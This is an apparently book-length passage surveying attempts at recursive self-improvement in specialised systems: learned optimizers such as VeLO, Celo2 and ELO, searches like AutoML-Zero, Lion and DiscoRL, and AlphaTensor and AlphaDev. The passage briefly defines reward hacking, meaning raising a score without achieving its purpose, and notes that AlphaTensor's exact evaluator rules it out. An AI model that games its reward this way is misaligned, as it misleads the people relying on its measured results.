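An optimizer that takes this much compute to train is worth building only if it saves time on new problems. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested whether VeLO does in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*. They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers on default settings, using four workloads from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium. They reached three negative conclusions.

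First, VeLO still has a hyperparameter. The user must specify how many steps the run will last, and VeLO sets its step sizes accordingly. Rezk and colleagues tried both the number of steps that would fit in the time limit and three quarters of that number. VeLO reached the training target in time only with the lower number on a task of predicting ad clicks, and only with the higher number on a task about molecules.

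Second, VeLO did not consistently find better solutions. The table gives the losses after a fixed number of steps (lower is better).

| Workload | VeLO, training | Best hand-designed, training | VeLO, validation | Best hand-designed, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement clicks | 0.1229 | 0.1220 | 0.1240 | 0.1237 |
| MRI scans | 0.2804 | 0.2692 | 0.2851 | 0.2850 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.1046 | 0.0470 | 1.5017 | 1.6345 |
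| Molecules | 0.0153 | 0.0165 | 0.0522 | 0.0462 |

Third, VeLO did not train faster. The benchmark gives a speed score of 1 to an optimizer that is the quickest on every workload. Adam scored 1.00 for reaching the training targets, and VeLO scored 0.19. VeLO scored highest for reaching the validation targets, with 0.71, and NAdamW was second with 0.49. Because VeLO was slow, it completed fewer steps in the time allowed. Rezk and colleagues suspect that this partly explains its lead, since it had less chance to overfit.

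Four workloads are a small sample, but losing to untuned rivals is a poor result for an optimizer whose main claimed advantage was that it needed no tuning. VeLO's developers had tested it on six MLCommons workloads, where it matched or beat tuned Adam on five. But they had compared it only with Adam, and different hand-designed optimizers do best on different workloads.

The claims hold up better on small problems. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) tested VeLO on 12 small tasks. VeLO improved on Adam with fixed standard settings by an average of 4.5%, while tuning Adam separately for each task gained 2.9%.

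### Three attempts at self-training

The 2020 optimizer had been trained on about 6,000 tasks, none of which involved training an optimizer. In the first attempt, Metz and colleagues used it in place of Adam as the meta-optimizer to train a new optimizer from random weights. For 10,000 outer steps, the new optimizer improved about as fast as it did under Adam with a hand-tuned learning rate. After that, it got worse. The 2020 optimizer had been trained only on runs of up to 10,000 steps, and the researchers suggested that training it on longer runs would help.

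They compared the result to the first time a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, can compile itself. A compiler does not get better by compiling itself, and the new optimizer was no better than the one Adam would have produced, so the result was far from recursive improvement.

The second attempt removed Adam altogether. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, started with ten optimizers that had random weights and let them train one another:

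1. Each optimizer practises on a wide range of tasks, and another member of the population updates its weights.
2. About every three hours, the system tests two members on 100 tasks. It keeps the better one's weights and the choice of optimizer that trains it.
3. Half the time, the system then picks a different member at random to do the training. Occasionally it also changes the length of the practice windows.

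The population ran for ten days on 500,000 processor cores. At first the optimizers diverged or learned very slowly, because the optimizers training them were random too. After several days they matched Adam with a single learning rate. They then improved faster because better optimizers were training them, and eventually they outperformed Adam even when its learning rate was tuned for each task.

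This is the clearest case of a specialised system speeding up its own improvement. A network that could only train other networks got better at it, which accelerated its own training. But the final comparison used tasks from the same collection the optimizers had been trained on. Metz and colleagues also did not report a matching run with Adam as the meta-optimizer, so the feedback loop may have reached the same result more slowly than Adam would have. People chose the tasks, the design of the optimizers and the selection rule, and none of these improved as the loop ran.

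The third attempt came in the VeLO paper, which described earlier self-trained optimizers as too unreliable to take over meta-training completely. In the easiest tests, VeLO trained new optimizers that each had to handle only a single small task. It matched or beat Adam in most of these tests but diverged in one. When VeLO trained an optimizer with the same design as VeLO on a handful of small image tasks, the training became unstable. A batch four times as large stabilized it, but VeLO still lagged behind well-tuned Adam.

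In the full-scale test, VeLO trained a copy of its own design on about 4,000 machines, using the same kind of tasks VeLO had been trained on. The copy improved at first, then diverged after about 500 steps. Metz and colleagues then had VeLO train an optimizer of the older 2020 design, which kept improving over three days. They still concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach", because training an optimizer was too unlike the tasks VeLO had been trained on.

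VeLO could train its simpler predecessor but not another optimizer of its own design, so the changes that made it a better optimizer apparently also made it harder to train. In Burtsev's formula, this would be a rise in σ, the rate at which further progress gets harder. The full-scale tests were too expensive to repeat with careful variations, so the cause of the failure remains uncertain.

### Muon and Celo2

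While learned optimizers struggled with large models, people designed a better rule by hand. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. Adam treats each weight separately, but Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. It averages the recent gradients into a matrix M, which one can write as

M = U S Vᵀ

The columns of U and V are directions, and S holds the strength of the update along each of them. Muon replaces M with approximately U Vᵀ, which makes all the strengths equal, a step called orthogonalization. If the average gradient is 100 times stronger in one direction than in another, Muon still moves the weights about equally far in both, so directions that rarely appear in the data have more influence on the update. Muon computes the replacement with a short series of matrix multiplications called the Newton–Schulz iteration. Adam updates the weights that do not suit orthogonalization,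 such as the vectors that represent words.

Celo2, which Moudgil and colleagues released in February 2026, builds on Muon. Its meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours, compared with almost three million chip-hours (4,000 TPU-months) for VeLO. The meta-training used four collections of images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, in runs of at most 2,000 steps. Celo2 still transferred to a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than any model used in its meta-training. Training stayed stable, and the results were competitive with tuned AdamW and better than VeLO's.

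Celo2 did this largely by leaving less to be learned. VeLO set its own step sizes over the whole run. With Celo2, a person tries several learning rates, keeps the best and applies a standard schedule that raises the rate briefly and then lowers it. The learned network only proposes a direction for each update. Muon's orthogonalization reshapes the proposed update, another hand-written step sets its overall size, and AdamW updates the weights that do not form matrices. A simpler version without orthogonalization or AdamW also trained a 124-million-parameter language model stably, but with a higher loss.

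Moudgil and colleagues isolated the learned part's contribution by comparing Muon with a version of Celo2 that differs only in orthogonalizing the learned network's output instead of an average of past gradients. On the 124-million-parameter model, Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the final difference was negligible, with a loss of 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. Almost all of Celo2's final performance therefore came from parts that people had designed.

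Celo2 did not do well everywhere either. When Choi and colleagues ran it in its recommended configuration on their 12 small tasks, it finished 6% behind Adam with standard settings. It was slightly ahead on networks that process graphs, but on an image task it classified 16% of pictures correctly, compared with 25% for Adam.

### ELO

Celo2 had practised only on short runs, and learned optimizers tend to fail on long ones. In July, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* with a meta-training method called ELO. They observed that every practice run normally starts from a fresh model, so most of the computing goes into the early stage of training, even after the optimizer has mastered it. ELO saves the model at the point where its loss was lowest, just before progress stalled or reversed. Most later runs resume from a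 saved model, which gives the optimizer more practice at the stage where it fails.

On its own this made meta-training unstable, because the optimizer met the hardest stage before it had learned the basics. ELO therefore has it imitate a hand-designed expert first:

meta-loss = (1 − p) × imitation loss + p × task loss

The number p rises from 0 to 1 during meta-training, so the optimizer at first learns only to copy the expert's steps and by the end learns only from the task loss. This means it can in principle surpass the expert. The imitation loss has separate terms for the direction and size of each step, and weights of 0.7 for direction and 0.3 for size worked best. Muon was the best expert for Celo2's design, and Adam was the best for a simpler design that treats each weight separately.

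The ELO version of Celo2, meta-trained for under seven GPU-hours, beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. A vision transformer trained with it reached 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.0% with AdamW. At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon beat the ELO version, which still did substantially better than the original Celo2. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones. They think larger-scale meta-training would help, but they lacked the resources to test this.

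Choi and colleagues meta-trained an optimizer in 0.87 GPU-hours. It gained 5.3% over standard Adam on the 12 small tasks but only tied with Adam on a language model of 110 million parameters. This trend makes recursion less promising, because the gains shrink as models approach the sizes on which AI companies spend most of their computing.

ELO also depends on hand-designed optimizers in more ways than Celo2 does. It keeps the tuned learning rate and Muon's orthogonalization, learns by copying Muon, and uses AdamW as the meta-optimizer. ELO can also copy a better rule when people invent one, but this makes it a way of refining human designs, and people still supply the main advances.

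### Since VeLO

No later work appears to have used a learned optimizer alone to train a better one. Researchers have continued to use Adam, even to train new kinds of learned optimizer. *GradMetaNet* (2025), for example, reports 50,000 steps of meta-training with Adam.

The latest attempt at self-improving optimization relies on general-purpose models. In *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026), a language-model agent rewrites the optimizer's code while a network trains. Between runs, a second agent revises the first one's instructions and its library of tested code. Over five generations, these revisions raised scores on the three tasks used to develop them. On six other tasks, the revised instructions improved the average score when GPT-5.5 or GPT-6.1 followed them, but lowered it with Claude Opus 5.5, the model that had written them. The second agent's own instructions stayed fixed, so the system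 did not get better at improving itself.

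## Searches for new learning rules: AutoML-Zero, Lion and DiscoRL

VeLO and its successors learn the numbers inside an update rule whose structure people designed. Three other projects, all by Google researchers, searched more widely for the rule itself, and none used a language model. AutoML-Zero (2020) evolved complete learning algorithms from school-level mathematical operations. Lion (2023) came from a similar search limited to optimizers. DiscoRL (2025) is a neural network used as a reinforcement-learning rule.

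### AutoML-Zero

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested how much of machine learning a search could produce from basic mathematical operations. Each candidate is a short program with three functions. Setup fills a small memory with starting values, Predict turns an input into an answer, and Learn changes the memory once the correct answer is available. The programs can use 65 operations, such as taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The researchers chose operations that people typically learn by high school, and left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

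The search starts from empty programs and repeats four steps:

1. Pick ten programs at random from the population and copy the best one.
2. Change the copy at random, by adding or removing an instruction, altering one of an instruction's arguments, or rewriting a whole function.
3. Score the copy on small tasks. Predict and Learn take turns on the training examples, then Predict runs alone on the validation examples.
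4. Add the copy to the population and remove the oldest program.

Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Real and colleagues drew random programs for tasks as simple as fitting a linear formula, allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the program's length to that of a known solution. Even with these restrictions, only one program in ten million beat a hand-written reference on the linear task, and about one in 10¹² did on another trivial task. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the linear task, and its advantage grew as tasks got harder. In architecture search, by contrast, Li and Talwalkar had found random search nearly as good as the elaborate methods.

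The search made up for this rarity with speed. One processor core could get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, because the tasks were tiny and the system recognised programs that behaved like earlier ones. At that rate, the 10,000 processes in the main experiments could get through more than 10¹³ programs in five days.

In the most striking result, the search produced a two-layer neural network together with backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradients. It was given 100 tasks, and the correct answers for each were the outputs of a small neural network with its own weights. When given only one such task, the search wrote that network's weights into the program as constants, which solved no other task. The search was easier because it was again restricted to the operations and program length that a two-layer network needs.

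AutoML-Zero then removed those restrictions for a harder test, in which programs had to tell apart two categories of CIFAR-10 photographs. In 13 of 20 searches, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new pairs of categories. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy on the full-size photographs, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network. This program added noise to its inputs, rescaled its gradients to a fixed length and combined the weights from all its training steps. Researchers already knew versions of all these techniques.

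The search also adapted programs to the amount of training. A learning rate that falls over time appeared in all 30 runs when programs had 10 passes through the data, but in only 3 of 30 when they had 100.

However, a two-layer network is a weak baseline. A year earlier, DARTS had found networks that sorted images into all ten CIFAR-10 categories with 97% accuracy. AutoML-Zero's programs could not express convolution, the sliding filters that such networks rely on. They also had no loops, so the search would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately.

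### Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, kept the evolutionary method but searched only for an optimizer. Each program received the gradient as an input and could use 45 mathematical functions, and the population began as copies of AdamW. Good programs were still rare, and the best of two million random programs was much worse than AdamW.

Each candidate trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one TPU chip. About 90% of candidates repeated the calculation of an earlier program, so the system could reuse the earlier score. The search took about 3,000 TPU-days, roughly a fortieth of VeLO's meta-training.

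The models that Chen and colleagues wanted to train could be more than 10,000 times larger than the test tasks, so a program could score best in the search and still be useless for training them. In half of 50 runs, the search began to overfit early, and scores on the small tasks kept rising while results on a task about 500 times larger got worse. The researchers therefore tried promising programs on a task ten times larger than the original, and tested only those that beat the baseline on one 100 times larger.

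The winning program still contained a good deal of clutter. An automatic check removed statements that had no effect on the output, which made up about 70% of a typical program by the end of a search. People did the rest. They deleted an arcsine and a limit on the gradient's size because results were just as good without them. They noticed that three lines, which squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result, only computed its sign. They also merged two running averages. With constants rounded to 0.9 and 1.1, the program's two steps for updating its memory v from the gradient g reduce to one:

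−0.1g + 1.1(0.1g + 0.9v) = 0.01g + 0.99v

The result is Lion, short for "evolved sign momentum". In the notation used earlier for gradient descent, its rule is:

uₜ = sign(β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − α(uₜ + λφₜ)

mₜ = β₂mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ

Here m is a running average of past gradients, λ sets how strongly the weights shrink at each step, and the usual values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. Suppose m is 0.02 and the new gradient is −0.1. The mixture is 0.018 − 0.01 = 0.008, which is positive, so the weight goes down by α (ignoring the shrinkage). A gradient of −0.3 would make the mixture negative, and the weight would go up by the same amount. Every weight moves equally far at every step, whereas Adam scales each step to the weight's recent gradients.

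People had already designed optimizers that use only the sign of the gradient. Lion's two mixing rates are new, and they let it keep a long memory of past gradients while giving the latest gradient more influence on the current step. In *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a separate evolutionary search also found sign-based updates, though with some of Adam's scaling.

Chen and colleagues reported that, in image tasks, Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of one type of network by up to 2 points and cut the computing needed for one kind of training by up to a factor of five. It also needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two. Google adopted it for a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

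The gains on language models were smaller. Models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters had the same perplexity whether they were trained with Lion or with Adafactor, a hand-designed optimizer, but those trained with Lion did slightly better on a set of language tasks.

### How Lion compares with a well-tuned AdamW

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many new optimizers had reported gains because they were compared with poorly tuned baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. Using the same settings for every optimizer is also unfair, because Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1.

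Wen and colleagues therefore tuned 11 optimizers separately on language models with 0.1 to 0.5 billion parameters, then tested a few at 1.2 billion. They defined speedup as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needed. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but it fell further behind as models grew. For training language models, the search had found a rule that works about as well as AdamW, its starting point, and uses less memory.

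The advantage of hand-designed optimizers also shrinks as models get larger. The fastest ones, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues extrapolate that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with a standard amount of training text. Some developers have still found the switch from AdamW worthwhile, and the large Chinese model Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of Muon.

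The shrinking gains are a particular problem for automated searches, because only small models are cheap enough to train thousands of times.

### DiscoRL

In reinforcement learning, the optimizer is only part of the learning rule. Another part turns rewards into a training signal, which is difficult because a reward may arrive long after the action that led to it. Most hand-designed rules have the agent predict its future reward, called the value, and favour actions that lead to higher values.

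In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced the Learned Policy Gradient, a rule that a system learned entirely from toy environments. The system developed its own substitute for the value function and learned to bootstrap, which means using an agent's later predictions to correct its earlier ones. The rule also worked on Atari video games, though the paper described its performance there only as "non-trivial".

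Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, scaled up this approach and published the result, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. A DiscoRL agent outputs a policy (the probability of each action) and several predictions. Some of these have a fixed meaning, such as the value of an action, but two sets, y and z, are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, reads a short stretch of the agent's outputs and rewards and produces a target for each output. The agent then trains to reduce the loss

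L(θ) = E[D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux]

The hats mark targets, π is the policy, θ is the agent's weights, and D measures the distance between two probability distributions. L_aux is the loss on the predictions with fixed meanings. If the agent goes left with probability 0.5 and the target is 0.8, a common choice of D gives 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19, and training moves the probability towards 0.8. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless.

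Many agents improve the meta-network together. Each plays in its own environment and learns from the shared meta-network. The system then estimates how well the agents perform and computes a meta-gradient, the direction in which to change the meta-network's weights η so that agents trained with it score higher:

∇J(η) ≈ E[(∇_η θ)(∇_θ J(θ))]

The first factor describes how a small change in the meta-network would have changed an agent's weights, and the second describes how that change in the weights would have affected the agent's score J. The first factor takes a lot of computation because, as with learned optimizers, the system must trace the effect back through many updates. DiscoRL used a method from *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) that reorders such calculations, reducing the memory they need by more than a factor of ten.

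The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it scored 13.86 on those games, higher than any published hand-designed rule, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. The score averages the middle half of the results, so a few extreme games cannot dominate it. Disco57 also took less time than MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program that plans its moves with a learned model of the game.

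Disco57 had learned from the same 57 games, so environments outside its training are a better test. On ProcGen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels, it beat published methods. On NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, it reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition without using the hand-made subtasks that can help agents learn the game.

Training the rule on more environments improved it. Disco103 was also trained on ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other reported benchmark. It matched human players on Crafter, a survival game, and came close to MuZero's results on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, although its training included neither game.

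| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | Atari | Atari, ProcGen, DMLab-30 |
| Agents | 128 | 206 |
| TPU cores | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Hours | 64 | 60 |

The version with more environments also used more agents and nearly twice the computing, so comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of variety. Oh and colleagues conclude that automated methods may lead the design of reinforcement-learning algorithms in future, because such methods improve with more data and computing. People still design the agent's network, the form of the loss and the procedure that trains the meta-network.

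### Outside tests of DiscoRL

No outside group appears to have repeated the discovery process, but Google DeepMind released Disco103's weights, and others have tested the finished rule. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) compared it with standard hand-designed rules on small tasks and found mixed results. In a game of catching a ball that never stops bouncing, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN, a hand-designed rule from 2015, scored 0.77. On a tracking task, DQN scored higher, 0.96 to 0.73.

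In another experiment, Luo reversed a game's controls partway through training. Disco103 seemed to recover better than DQN, but the advantage disappeared when DQN's store of past experience was the same size as Disco103's. All 30 attempts to learn the Atari game Pong failed after a million interactions. The first layer of the agent's network had stopped responding to its input, so the setup may have caused the failures rather than the rule.

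*GREMLIN* (2026) ran Disco103 on six standard tasks with 4 million decisions per agent, far fewer than in the original Atari tests. On Qbert, Disco103 averaged 874 points and DQN averaged 409, though the five Disco103 agents differed widely. The main experiment trained a new rule on randomly generated environments instead of ones designed by people. That rule scored below DQN on all six tasks and below Disco103 on five, which suggests that choosing the environments is a large part of what people contribute.

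There is no published evidence that DiscoRL has trained a language model. In *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule*, a hobbyist who converted Disco103 to the widely used PyTorch software hoped to try this but gave no results. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) comes closer by using evolution to search for one component of GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for teaching language models to reason, but it leaves the rest of the method as people designed it.

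### What people supplied and what they can read

| System | Supplied by people | Result of the search | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | 65 basic operations, a three-function layout, small tasks | a complete learning algorithm | a program, readable after long analysis |
| Lion | 45 functions, gradients, AdamW as a starting point | an optimizer | three short equations |
| DiscoRL | the agent's design, the form of the loss, the environments | targets for the agent to learn from | the weights of a neural network |

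AutoML-Zero started with the least human knowledge of the three, and the algorithm it found beat only a two-layer network. The search that produced Lion started from AdamW, and Lion roughly matched AdamW on language models. DiscoRL started with a modern agent already in place and found a rule that beat the best hand-designed rules on Atari. Three projects with different goals and budgets cannot establish a trend, but they fit the pattern from architecture search, where good results are much easier to find in a search space built with a lot of human knowledge.

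People could correct what AutoML-Zero found because its programs were readable. A program might set its learning rate to the product of a vector with itself, only because that product happened to be a good value on the search tasks. Real and colleagues found such lines by hand and replaced them with constants that they could tune. Nobody can edit DiscoRL in this way. Luo had to erase its internal memory during training to find out what the memory does. Without it, agents could learn one simple game only across a thousandfold range of reward sizes, compared with a millionfold range when the memory was intact.

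Researchers can sometimes translate a network into a formula. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 project in which researchers studied a small learned rule and wrote an equation for it by hand. But in the paper's own experiments, automatic translation worked poorly for rules that have a memory or take many inputs, and DiscoRL's rule does both.

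Searching directly for readable rules, as the Lion team did, can take 30,000 evaluations per run, which is often impractical when each evaluation requires training an agent in a simulated environment. Goldie and colleagues found that a language model needs only tens of attempts, provided it starts from a good existing algorithm.

None of the three projects used its result to improve its own search. Some researchers in the 1980s looked for programs that improve themselves, but AutoML-Zero dropped that requirement. Lion trains neural networks, but the evolutionary search that found it has no network of its own to train. DiscoRL produces better game-playing agents, but those agents do not design learning rules.

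## Game-playing systems turned on algorithms and chips: AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaChip

Every neural network depends on arithmetic, low-level code and chips. A specialised system that improved any of these could speed up AI research without changing a learning rule, and might also speed up its own training. Google and its laboratory DeepMind have tried to improve all three. AlphaTensor (2022) searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, AlphaDev (2023) writes short sorting programs, and AlphaChip (2021) arranges the components of a chip. Each treats its problem as a single-player game. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev both adapt AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess.

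### AlphaTensor and the multiplication game

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices is most of the work in training or running a neural network. The schoolbook method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with eight multiplications, two for each entry of the result. If the entries are a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄, reading left to right and top to bottom, the second entry of the result is c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

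m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄)

m₂ = (a₃ + a₄)b₁

m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄)

m₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁)

m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄

m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂)

m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄)

The entries of the result are c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, c₂ = m₃ + m₅, c₃ = m₂ + m₄ and c₄ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. In c₂, for example, the two a₁b₄ terms cancel, which leaves the correct entry, a₁b₂ + a₂b₄.

Strassen's method needs 18 additions instead of four, but this matters little for large matrices, because the entries can be blocks of a larger matrix, and multiplying two blocks takes far longer than adding them. Applied repeatedly to matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the method uses about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. In general, a method that multiplies n × n matrices with R multiplications can multiply N × N matrices in time that grows as N to the power logₙ R. The exponent is 3 for the schoolbook method and about 2.81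 for Strassen's.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such methods into a game. In the 2 × 2 case it works like this:

1. The board is a 4 × 4 × 4 block of cells. Cell (i, j, k) holds a 1 if the product aᵢbⱼ belongs in cₖ and a 0 otherwise, so the game starts with eight 1s.
2. A move consists of three lists of numbers, u, v and w. It stands for one multiplication: u and v give the mixture of a's and the mixture of b's to multiply, and w gives the entries of the result that receive the product.
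3. The game subtracts uᵢvⱼwₖ from every cell.
4. Each move costs one point, and the game ends when every cell is 0 or the player runs out of moves.

Strassen's m₃ shows why the game is hard. It clears the 1 for a₁b₂ in c₂ but puts a 1 or −1 in three cells that held 0. The board then has ten non-zero cells instead of eight, so a player who looked only one move ahead would never choose m₃, even though later moves clear the added entries.

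An empty board proves that the moves form a correct method for all matrices. The evaluator is therefore exact, which rules out reward hacking (raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure).

In most of the interesting cases, the player has more than 10¹² possible moves at each turn. AlphaTensor's neural network takes the board as input and outputs promising moves and an estimate of how many more the game will take. A tree search uses these to explore sequences of moves, and the network learns from the finished games. The researchers also made five million practice puzzles by adding up random moves, which is easy and gives each puzzle a known solution. Training took a week, with 64 TPU cores updating the network and another 1,600 processes playing games.

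AlphaTensor's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, where using Strassen's method twice takes 49. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Neural networks use ordinary numbers, so the result cannot speed them up. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found over 14,000 new methods for 4 × 4 matrices, but they all take 49 multiplications. It did reduce the count for some rectangular matrices, such as from 80 to 76 for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix.

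A second experiment rewarded AlphaTensor for measured speed. It looked for ways to multiply matrices with 8,192 rows by splitting each into 16 blocks, and the researchers timed the results on two chips, an NVIDIA V100 and Google's TPU v2. The team's announcement, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (2022), reports that the methods it found ran 10–20% faster than the usual one. These methods used the same number of multiplications as Strassen's method applied twice, so part of the gain was his. AlphaTensor contributed by arranging the additions so that the chip could combine them efficiently.

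Fawzi and colleagues did not report how much faster a neural network would train with these methods. The gain would be below 10–20%, because training also involves other work. They also did not report using the methods to train AlphaTensor, which ran on newer TPUs than the one in the experiment. Methods tuned for one of the two chips did poorly on the other, so speeding up AlphaTensor's training would probably have required another search.

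### Later records in matrix multiplication

AlphaTensor lowered the record for multiplying 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 multiplications to 96. Less than a month later, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in ℤ₂⁵ˣ⁵*, transformed its solution into one with 95, without using a neural network. The same technique also reduced the schoolbook method for 4 × 4 matrices from 64 multiplications to 47, matching AlphaTensor's most famous result.

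Their technique became known as flip-graph search. Write a multiplication as A ⊗ B ⊗ C, where A and B are the two mixtures to multiply and C gives the destinations of the product. If two multiplications share a mixture, a "flip" replaces them with two others that have the same total effect:

A ⊗ B ⊗ C + A ⊗ B′ ⊗ C′ = A ⊗ B ⊗ (C + C′) + A ⊗ (B′ − B) ⊗ C′

A program makes flips at random. Occasionally one of the new mixtures is zero, and the method then needs one fewer multiplication. Every step keeps the method correct, so the program never has to correct a wrong answer.

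*GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) reports that searches of this kind held the modulo-2 records for 5 × 5, 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 matrices by September 2026. Its program makes over a billion moves a second on one GPU and lowered the 7 × 7 record from 248 to 245 multiplications. This kind of search involves no learning, which makes it the most specialised of the four grades. It overtook a trained network because each move takes so little compute.

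| Matrices | Arithmetic | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 × 4 | ordinary | 49 | 49 | 48 |
| 5 × 5 | modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95, then fewer |

For the 48 in the middle row, AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system built on language models, found a method that needs complex numbers. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) then removed that requirement.

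The practical benefit is small so far. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduces the additions and similar operations in the 48-multiplication method from 315 to 204, and presents versions that need even fewer by first re-encoding the matrices. The best version takes about 5.67 × N^2.792 operations for N × N matrices, compared with 5 × N^2.807 for the best version of Strassen's method. Based on those leading terms alone, the newer method needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about 4,500 rows.

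Mathematicians have also wanted to know how low the power of N can go. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that it is at most 9/4, or 2.25, well below the previous bound of about 2.37. In November it released a proof that no method can do better, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. These results won't make neural networks faster. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed an explicit algorithm whose power comes as close to 9/4 as one likes, but calls it "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous. The November proof does limit how far any search can lower the power, and the remaining gains are in constant factors and in matrices of practical size.

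### AlphaDev and the assembly game

DeepMind (2023) argued that as chips approach their physical limits, the code that runs on them has to improve. AlphaDev works on assembly code, the simple instructions that a processor carries out, such as copying a number or comparing two. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, used it mainly on programs that sort up to five numbers. These programs matter because sorting a long list involves breaking it into many short pieces and sorting those.

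AlphaDev starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per turn, and a single wrong instruction can ruin the program. After each turn, the game runs the unfinished program on a set of test lists and gives a reward based on how correctly it sorts them. The game also rewards short programs or, in some experiments, fast ones.

AlphaDev found a program to sort three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. For four numbers it matched the human 28, and for five it needed 42 instead of 46. One saving came from removing a redundant comparison. The human program computed the smallest of A, B and C, even though an earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C. The smaller of A and B is then the smallest of all three, and finding it takes one fewer instruction. The researchers checked by brute force that no program for sorting three numbers has fewer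 than 17 instructions.

The team translated the programs into C++ and submitted them to libc++, the LLVM project's standard C++ library. The maintainers accepted them, making the first change to those routines in over a decade. Sorting became up to 70% faster for five numbers and about 1.7% faster for more than 250,000.

The 70% improvement was measured against the library's old code, so it overstates AlphaDev's lead over human programmers. Much of it came from removing branches, the points where a program chooses between two paths, which the best human programs had already done. AlphaDev's programs were at most four instructions shorter than the best human designs.

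Mankowitz and colleagues also tested whether the neural network was necessary by comparing AlphaDev with a program that changes instructions at random and usually keeps changes that help. This random search failed to match AlphaDev when it started from nothing, but when it started from a good human program, it matched AlphaDev on all three fixed list lengths and used less computing. AlphaDev kept its advantage on programs that must handle lists of different lengths, where the shortest program is often not the fastest. In those harder cases, AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs, while the random search examined as many as 31 trillion.

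None of this made AlphaDev better at finding programs. It uses its computing power to run a neural network and a tree search, and sorting is a negligible part of both. Sorting is also a negligible part of AI training in general, so even much faster sorting would hardly have affected the pace of AI research.

### AlphaChip

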